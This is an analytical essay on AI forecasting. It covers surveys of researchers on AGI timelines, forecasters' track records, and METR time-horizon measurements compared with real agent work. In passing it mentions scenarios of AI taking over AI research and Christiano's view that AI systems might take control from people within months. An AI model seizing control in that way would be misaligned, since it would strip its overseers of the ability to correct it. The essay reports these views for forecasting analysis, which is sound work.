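Scher's figure measures how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small one that gets the same score with 10²⁴ FLOP. This counts as a hundredfold gain in efficiency, even though the company had to train the large model first.

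Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used small models to test many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023, and could account for less than a tenfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated. Gundlach's team attributed most of the difference to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute. A single yearly rate is therefore misleading, because the same invention can help little in a small experiment and a great deal in a large run. If many of the gains appear only at large scale, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in efficiency.

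The effect of a spending limit depends largely on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If flat spending cut the growth in training compute to 1.49 times a year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, but each tenfold gain would take about 80 per cent longer. If algorithms instead improved 60-fold a year, each tenfold gain would take only about 27 per cent longer.

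The lower estimates better indicate whether AI will gain new abilities, because they depend less on imitating larger models. Both calculations omit the effect of having less new compute for experiments.

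## What AI researchers said when surveyed, 2012 to 2026

Even if compute keeps growing quickly until about 2030, nobody can calculate whether that will be enough for general intelligence. The judgements so far have come from a fairly small number of outspoken writers. Surveys give a better idea of how many researchers share their doubts about when machines will match people and whether runaway improvement would follow.

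Such surveys predate the current argument. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) mentions a poll that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, took at a London lecture series in 1972. Most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away, and they were right.

### Who counts as an expert?

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 answered. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the most cited authors, the median date for a 50 per cent chance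 was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that this would happen within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The most cited authors gave 5 and 50 per cent. So even in a sample that leaned towards AGI enthusiasts, few people expected a sudden jump to superintelligence.

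Walsh criticised that lean in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose participants predicted early dates, as could be expected. He asked about 200 AI and robotics researchers and several hundred readers of a news site a similar question. The researchers' median dates for a 50 per cent chance were in the early 2060s, more than twenty years later than the readers'.

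In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 senior researchers, all Fellows of the AAAI, when they expected superintelligence, and 80 answered. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent thought it would take longer than that, and 25 per cent answered "never". Respondents included Brooks and Hinton, who later disagreed sharply about how soon superintelligence might happen.

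### Is the intelligence explosion argument right?

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked researchers about Good's loop itself. They wrote to all 1,634 authors they could reach who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Some of them judged the following argument. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, their work will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The respondents said how likely it was that the argument was broadly correct:

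| Answer | Probability it stands for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. The question's premise was that AI does nearly all the research, so these doubts concern the feedback loop, not how soon AI could take over the work. The answers are therefore the most direct evidence that many researchers doubted an explosion, and not only because they expected AGI to arrive late.

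When Grace's team repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, a majority gave the argument at least an about-even chance of being right. Half of the 2016 respondents had done the same, so this was not a reversal. "About even" covers 41 to 60 per cent, and whether most researchers look sceptical depends on whether this middle group is counted with the doubters or the believers.

### A date that keeps getting closer

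Grace's team also asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out tasks that inherently call for a human, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the group has kept the questions almost the same since. Its results are therefore easier to compare with each other than with those of other surveys.

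| Year of survey | Who answered | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 conference authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | About 2060 |
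| 2023 | 2,778 authors, 1,714 on this question | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |

The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Some people from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The overall forecast then jumped thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that forecasts for many narrower milestones also moved substantially earlier.

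AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, from a survey conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 answers, 1,580 of them from people who belonged in the sample. In eight years the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18. A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, so the long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the early dates were too late. It doesn't show whether the present date is also too late, or by how much.

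A median date also does not show how much chance the same people give to much earlier dates. In the combined forecast of 2023, high-level machine intelligence had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, only four years ahead. Someone with that forecast doubts that it is near but would not be astonished if it arrived soon.

### Two questions, half a century apart

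Grace's team asked other respondents, chosen at random, a slightly different question. It first asked about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about the year when machines could do all occupations better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2138, 77 years later than for all tasks. The gap fell to 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in December 2024, when the dates were 2098 for all occupations and 2042 for all tasks.

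An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation too, and the forecast date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Perhaps people who have just thought about a surgeon's work notice more obstacles than people who think about "tasks" in general, but that is a guess, and the survey papers don't give a definite explanation. A change of wording moves the median by half a century, so the respondents evidently didn't have a settled forecast in mind, and whether the right median is 2042 or 2047 matters little.

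Small changes in the definition also change the forecasts. In the 2018 conference survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the median estimate was 25 years until there was a 50 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of human tasks, and 50 years for 99 per cent of tasks.

### What the AAAI panel asked in 2025

The best-known recent figure for researchers' doubts comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research published in March of that year. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to write it, including Brooks, Stuart Russell, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. The 2025 panel also surveyed AAAI's community. Of the 475 people who answered, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in company research, and about a fifth were students.

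On the question that made headlines, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Current systems still lacked several abilities, including long-term planning, continual learning and a basic understanding of the real world, and doubters such as LeCun had named much the same ones.

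The 76 per cent figure probably comes from well under 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). People who pick a topic are likely to care about it. Among those who picked embodied AI, for example, 75 per cent agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research.

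We also can't infer a date from the answer, since somebody might find the missing method next year. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, went further than the survey, since an approach can be useful without being enough on its own. The panel's own chapter on embodied AI states that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to building machines with human-level performance or beyond.

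A bigger difficulty is that the meaning of "current approaches" has changed. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so many respondents were probably thinking of larger pretrained models. Today the phrase would include reasoning models and agents. Nobody can judge the respondents' answer without knowing what they meant by the phrase. The companies' turn to reinforcement learning supports their answer if they meant pretraining alone, but developments over the past two years count against it if they meant neural networks trained with ever more compute.

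In the same survey, 61.8 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic methods, which work with explicit symbols and rules, would make up at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning. The language models that did so well at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months later wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so the estimate looks much too high, at least for mathematics.

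### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys a panel that includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies, so it isn't strictly a survey of AI researchers. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes the institute's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

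Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Oddly, this panel gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents had given sixteen months earlier, even though its definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The difference must come from who answered or how the questions were asked.

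The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks its panel members to predict how other members will judge the state of AI in a later year. An early report presented one such result as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and the institute reworded it after a complaint, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert thought that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, which isn't the same as a 23 per cent chance that it happens.

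The panel's experts also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites their 2025 forecasts of the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less, so a median can't represent both groups.

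Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller survey from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of those questioned, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent in three to five. Yet 52.4 per cent said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 per cent thought they might be.

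About 68 of the 103 thought AGI was here or less than five years away, and about 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 people must have believed both. Doubting current methods is therefore different from doubting that AGI is near, though journalists often treat them as the same when they quote the AAAI figure.

Cybernews also asked about AI recursively improving itself with little human involvement. About a quarter of respondents said AI could already do this, 21.4 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent thought it would take between three and twenty-five years. Only 2.9 per cent said it would never happen. The sample was so small that chance alone could shift the larger figures by nearly ten percentage points, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. But the answers differ so much from those Etzioni got in 2016 that some real change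 of opinion seems likely, even though the questions were different.

### Forecasters who expect it sooner

People who run AI companies or forecast AI full time usually give earlier dates, but often for something else:

| Forecast | What it is about | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2026 | AGI | Within a few years, possibly 2027 |
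| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that replaces an AI company's human programmers | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, early 2026 | AGI | About a 50% chance by 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median of October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by the strict definition above | Median of 2050 |

Kokotajlo's date and the experts' could both be right. An AI that replaces programmers needn't outperform the best lawyers, and it might be years before it can do other work at a price customers will accept. But Kokotajlo's milestone matters more for an intelligence explosion, because programming is a large part of AI research.

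Lee points out that nobody will be able to score the *State of AI Report*'s prediction properly, because the report doesn't define AGI. The report scores its own predictions every year, and it rated two of its ten predictions for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Nearly 2,000 people have answered the AGI question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. To count as AGI, a single system must pass a long conversational test with human judges, do well on exam and programming questions, and direct a robot that assembles a model car. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the median forecast in early 2026 as 2033, with a 25 per cent chance by 2029, and says the median was about fifty years away in 2020. The forecasts are now much closer to those of the companies than to those of the surveyed experts,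 but the forecasters read what the companies publish, so their agreement is only partly independent.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042, but researchers have also predicted smaller advances, some of which can be checked now. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to translate languages as well as an amateur by 2024, write good high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. The translation forecast was about right. Language models were writing good essays by 2023, three years early. It is too early to judge the truck forecast. In 2023, researchers gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment site from scratch or fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents were doing work of this kind well before 2028.

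Forecasts about mathematics were further off. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the median AI expert in 2030.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The people who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies. He found that what they had promised in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

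The same people look much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It listed five well-known predictions as settled by September 2026, and only the one about the mathematics olympiad had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's claim that radiologists would become obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

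The two records conflict less than they seem to, because they score predictions differently. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong, and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd measures how far off the predictions were. His method is the better guide for judging whether the singularity is near, because the size of the error matters more than the number of misses. But his data mostly cover benchmarks and revenue over a short period. People can underestimate future test scores and still be right that replacing whole occupations will take decades.

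### Commercial interest and distance

The usual complaint about early dates, that the people who give them have something to sell, doesn't apply to everyone who gives them. It is a good reason not to take the word of the heads of AI companies, who need investors to pay for data centres that make sense only if AI becomes far more useful. Musk's date for AGI has already moved from 2025 to 2026. But people with nothing to sell give similar dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and put his shares at risk by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned in October 2026 that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Both men think this would be very dangerous.

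Such people may still be unrepresentative, because someone who expects powerful AI soon is more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. Similarly, the people at AGI conferences in 2012 were more likely to believe in AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may be biased in the same way, because optimists about a field are more likely to join it.

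The opposite complaint is that academics are too far from the best systems. Two thirds of AAAI's respondents worked mainly in universities, and AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Low response rates add to the uncertainty. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the surveys are more reliable than critics suppose, and in 2023 her team found that most groups of researchers had answered at similar rates. That makes bias from differences the team could observe, such as where people worked, less likely, but people with strong opinions about the future may still have been more willing to answer.

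Academics' distance from the AI companies probably explains less about their forecasts than it seems to. They can use the public models but can't see unreleased ones or the companies' internal results, which may put them six months or a year behind. That lag could explain a forecast that is a few years too late, but hardly the difference between 2030 and 2050. Academics aren't neutral either. Many have spent their careers on methods that language models have pushed aside, so they have reasons to hope that language models won't be enough.

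Neither kind of bias seems large enough to settle the matter. The two groups disagree more because they are forecasting different things, and because they differ on whether a system that does most tasks well can soon do the rest. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. People who agree about the direction can easily differ by twenty years on the date.

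### Researchers who changed their minds

Hinton is the most famous researcher to shorten his forecast. In 2023 he said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. GPT-4 had impressed him, and he had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, because thousands of identical copies can each learn something different and share it all at once. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told the United States Senate the same year that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or centuries away, might be only years or decades away. He later contributed to the AGI chapter of the AAAI report.

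In 2025 Chollet said his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to five, because reasoning models had started to adapt to unfamiliar problems. His revision is more convincing than a general change of mood because he had said in advance which ability was missing and had built a test for it.

Others pushed their dates back during 2025. Kokotajlo's team had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo says that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and gives a new date of around 2030. The team's revised model put superintelligence in 2034. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*,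 says that many people had postponed their dates as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He gives the "enormous inertia" of the real world as another reason.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had returned to his earlier forecast of 2028 for automated programming, and his group published a further update in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions to a METR report on AI research that month. Dwarkesh Patel had expected in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning would hold AI back for years, but he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI and long known for expecting a gradual transition, thought that AI systems might take control from people within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

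Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics who were not persuaded. Patel, Christiano and Kokotajlo had all taken short timelines seriously for years, so their new dates show how people who follow AI closely read the latest evidence. They don't show that the wider field has come to agree with them. The last large survey of that field is now two years old.

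## 2025 to 2026: benchmark scores against real work

Forecasters who expect a singularity soon often start from a METR chart showing that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled every few months for years. Kokotajlo's group has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. Many doubters accept that agents have improved this fast on METR's tasks, but don't think they have improved as fast on ordinary work.

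### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR has kept its main steps:

1. Collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. Take the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average.
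3. Run the AI agent six times on each task.
4. Fit a curve that gives the probability of success for each length of task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half) and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 0.6, a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 20 per cent of the time on tasks ten times as long.

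An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a day, because the human testers have never seen the project before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires for this reason.

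The table shows how the estimates have grown. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports most of them in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
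| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold per year. The last row of the table comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year.

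The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR's error range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few that could set an upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Most of those tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to a progress report (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

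Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This affects the level of the time horizons more than their trend. If the testers took twice as long as they should have, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, and correcting the error would delay a forecast by one doubling, or about four months. The error would matter more if the testers were especially slow on long tasks, because the horizons would then appear to grow faster than they really do.

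*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to measuring their difficulty by how long they take people. Different things are indeed hard for people and machines; a calculator, for example, multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly. Within METR's set of tasks, though, the time a task takes people predicts fairly well whether a model will fail it.

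### Do small errors add up?

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a 500-step task, the chance is under 1 per cent.

LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models' errors compound as their answers get longer. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models regularly write longer answers than that and still solve hard mathematics problems, so either *e* is tiny or most errors do not ruin the answer.

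Ord proposed a similar model for agents in 2025. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, with the time horizon as the half-life:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth on three-hour tasks. Halving the failure rate doubles the model's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, so horizons could grow exponentially just because models make fewer mistakes.

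METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, so the model can be checked. Ord's formula puts these at 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 289 minutes (rounded to 4 hours and 50 minutes in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). The formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. For GPT-5, with a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes, the formula predicts 44 minutes, but the measured value was 25, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

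Ord has since withdrawn the assumption, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. The standard way to allow for this is to raise *t*/*h* to a power *K*, which gives *p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*K*). A constant risk means *K* = 1, and the two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a *K* of about 0.48. On a task four times as long as its horizon, the model should then succeed about 26 per cent of the time instead of 6, though it does worse on short tasks than Ord first thought.

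One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for a model. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks the model always fails account for many early failures, so an agent that hasn't gone wrong after an hour is probably working on a task it can do.

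Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine out of ten, the rate of fatal errors in the first example falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and "ability to adapt to mistakes", together with better reasoning and use of tools. Compounding errors therefore make long tasks harder to complete, but they don't set a fixed limit on the length of a task.

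This does not resolve Marcus's complaint about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that METR has no results for success rates of 95 or 99 per cent. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more very short tasks, and if even one task in a hundred were broken, no model could reach it.

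How much reliability matters depends on the work. When checking an answer is easy, an agent can try again, and one that succeeds half the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks, and retrying doesn't help with those. In a hospital or a bank, one undetected failure can do more harm than many successes do good.

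### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every result, no task involves other people or agents, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. In a real office, it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody has done it well.

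This could affect the trend as well as the level. Epoch AI found that progress sped up after reasoning models arrived, mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

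Even in programming, AI-written code that passes automatic tests is often not ready to use. In August 2025 METR tested agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Their code passed the projects' tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready to use. Common faults included missing documentation and poor test coverage. In a larger study from March 2026, maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and a rejected change may need only a little more work.

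METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tests models on work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

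This supports the doubters, and it matters for self-improvement because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. It is less clear how long the weakness will last. METR's staff have unusually demanding standards for evaluations, and when every model scores zero on a task, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether models are getting closer to succeeding.

### OpenAI's and Google's own records

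Until recently nobody outside the AI companies could compare benchmark horizons with the work agents do there. The technology writer Ramez Naam made that comparison in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted so that unclear requests and faulty tools don't count against the agents.

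Naam compares these lengths with the 80 per cent horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Part of this gap comes from differences in how fast people work. An expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so what METR counts as a ten-hour task could take a company researcher an hour. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. And if agents improved equally fast at both kinds of work, even the full 33-fold gap would delay them by only five doublings, or about a year and a half at the latest rate. Naam knows this, so his more important claim is that the gap is growing.

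Google released figures for only one period, which can't show a trend. OpenAI has published more. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The success rate had risen since January, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

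The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* counts the tasks agents completed on their own. The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures. The other rows are rough estimates made by fitting METR's curve to those figures, assuming that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
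| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the level of reliability required. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than its latest one. The 80 per cent horizon, which Naam uses, hardly moved. That estimate is less certain than the 50 per cent one, because it lies far outside the range of the two figures and would change a lot if either were slightly wrong. OpenAI's data support Naam's claim that OpenAI's agents are far from dependable, but they don't show that progress on real work is slow.

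OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This could bias the trend in either direction, because researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents or may have started to give them vaguer and harder ones.

The results also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent that involved launching them, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks complete can contain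 mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### More code, but not much more software

Success rates don't measure how much faster people work with AI. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on large open-source projects they had known for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but with AI they took 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

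People who cite the slowdown as evidence about today's AI are relying on results from old tools, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers also knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened will stay relevant for longer, because many claims about AI's usefulness rely on users' own reports. In OpenAI's November survey, for example, 27 of 28 researchers preferred help from the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

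METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and more than 50 developers. In February 2026 it reported that tasks took returning developers about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both margins of error included no effect. But between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thought its estimates were too low and decided to change the design.

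In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Hao He and colleagues (2026) studied whole projects instead of single tasks. They compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor with about 1,400 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The increase disappeared after two months, but the code stayed about 41 per cent more complex, and automatic checks gave about 30 per cent more warnings. The researchers' analysis suggests the extra complexity slowed later work. The result may not hold for newer models, because a better agent might also clean up such code.

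Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. This fits the bottlenecks Chollet described, since developers who write code faster still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the result. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time to try new programs, and a tool that someone writes for private use may save hours without appearing in the figures.

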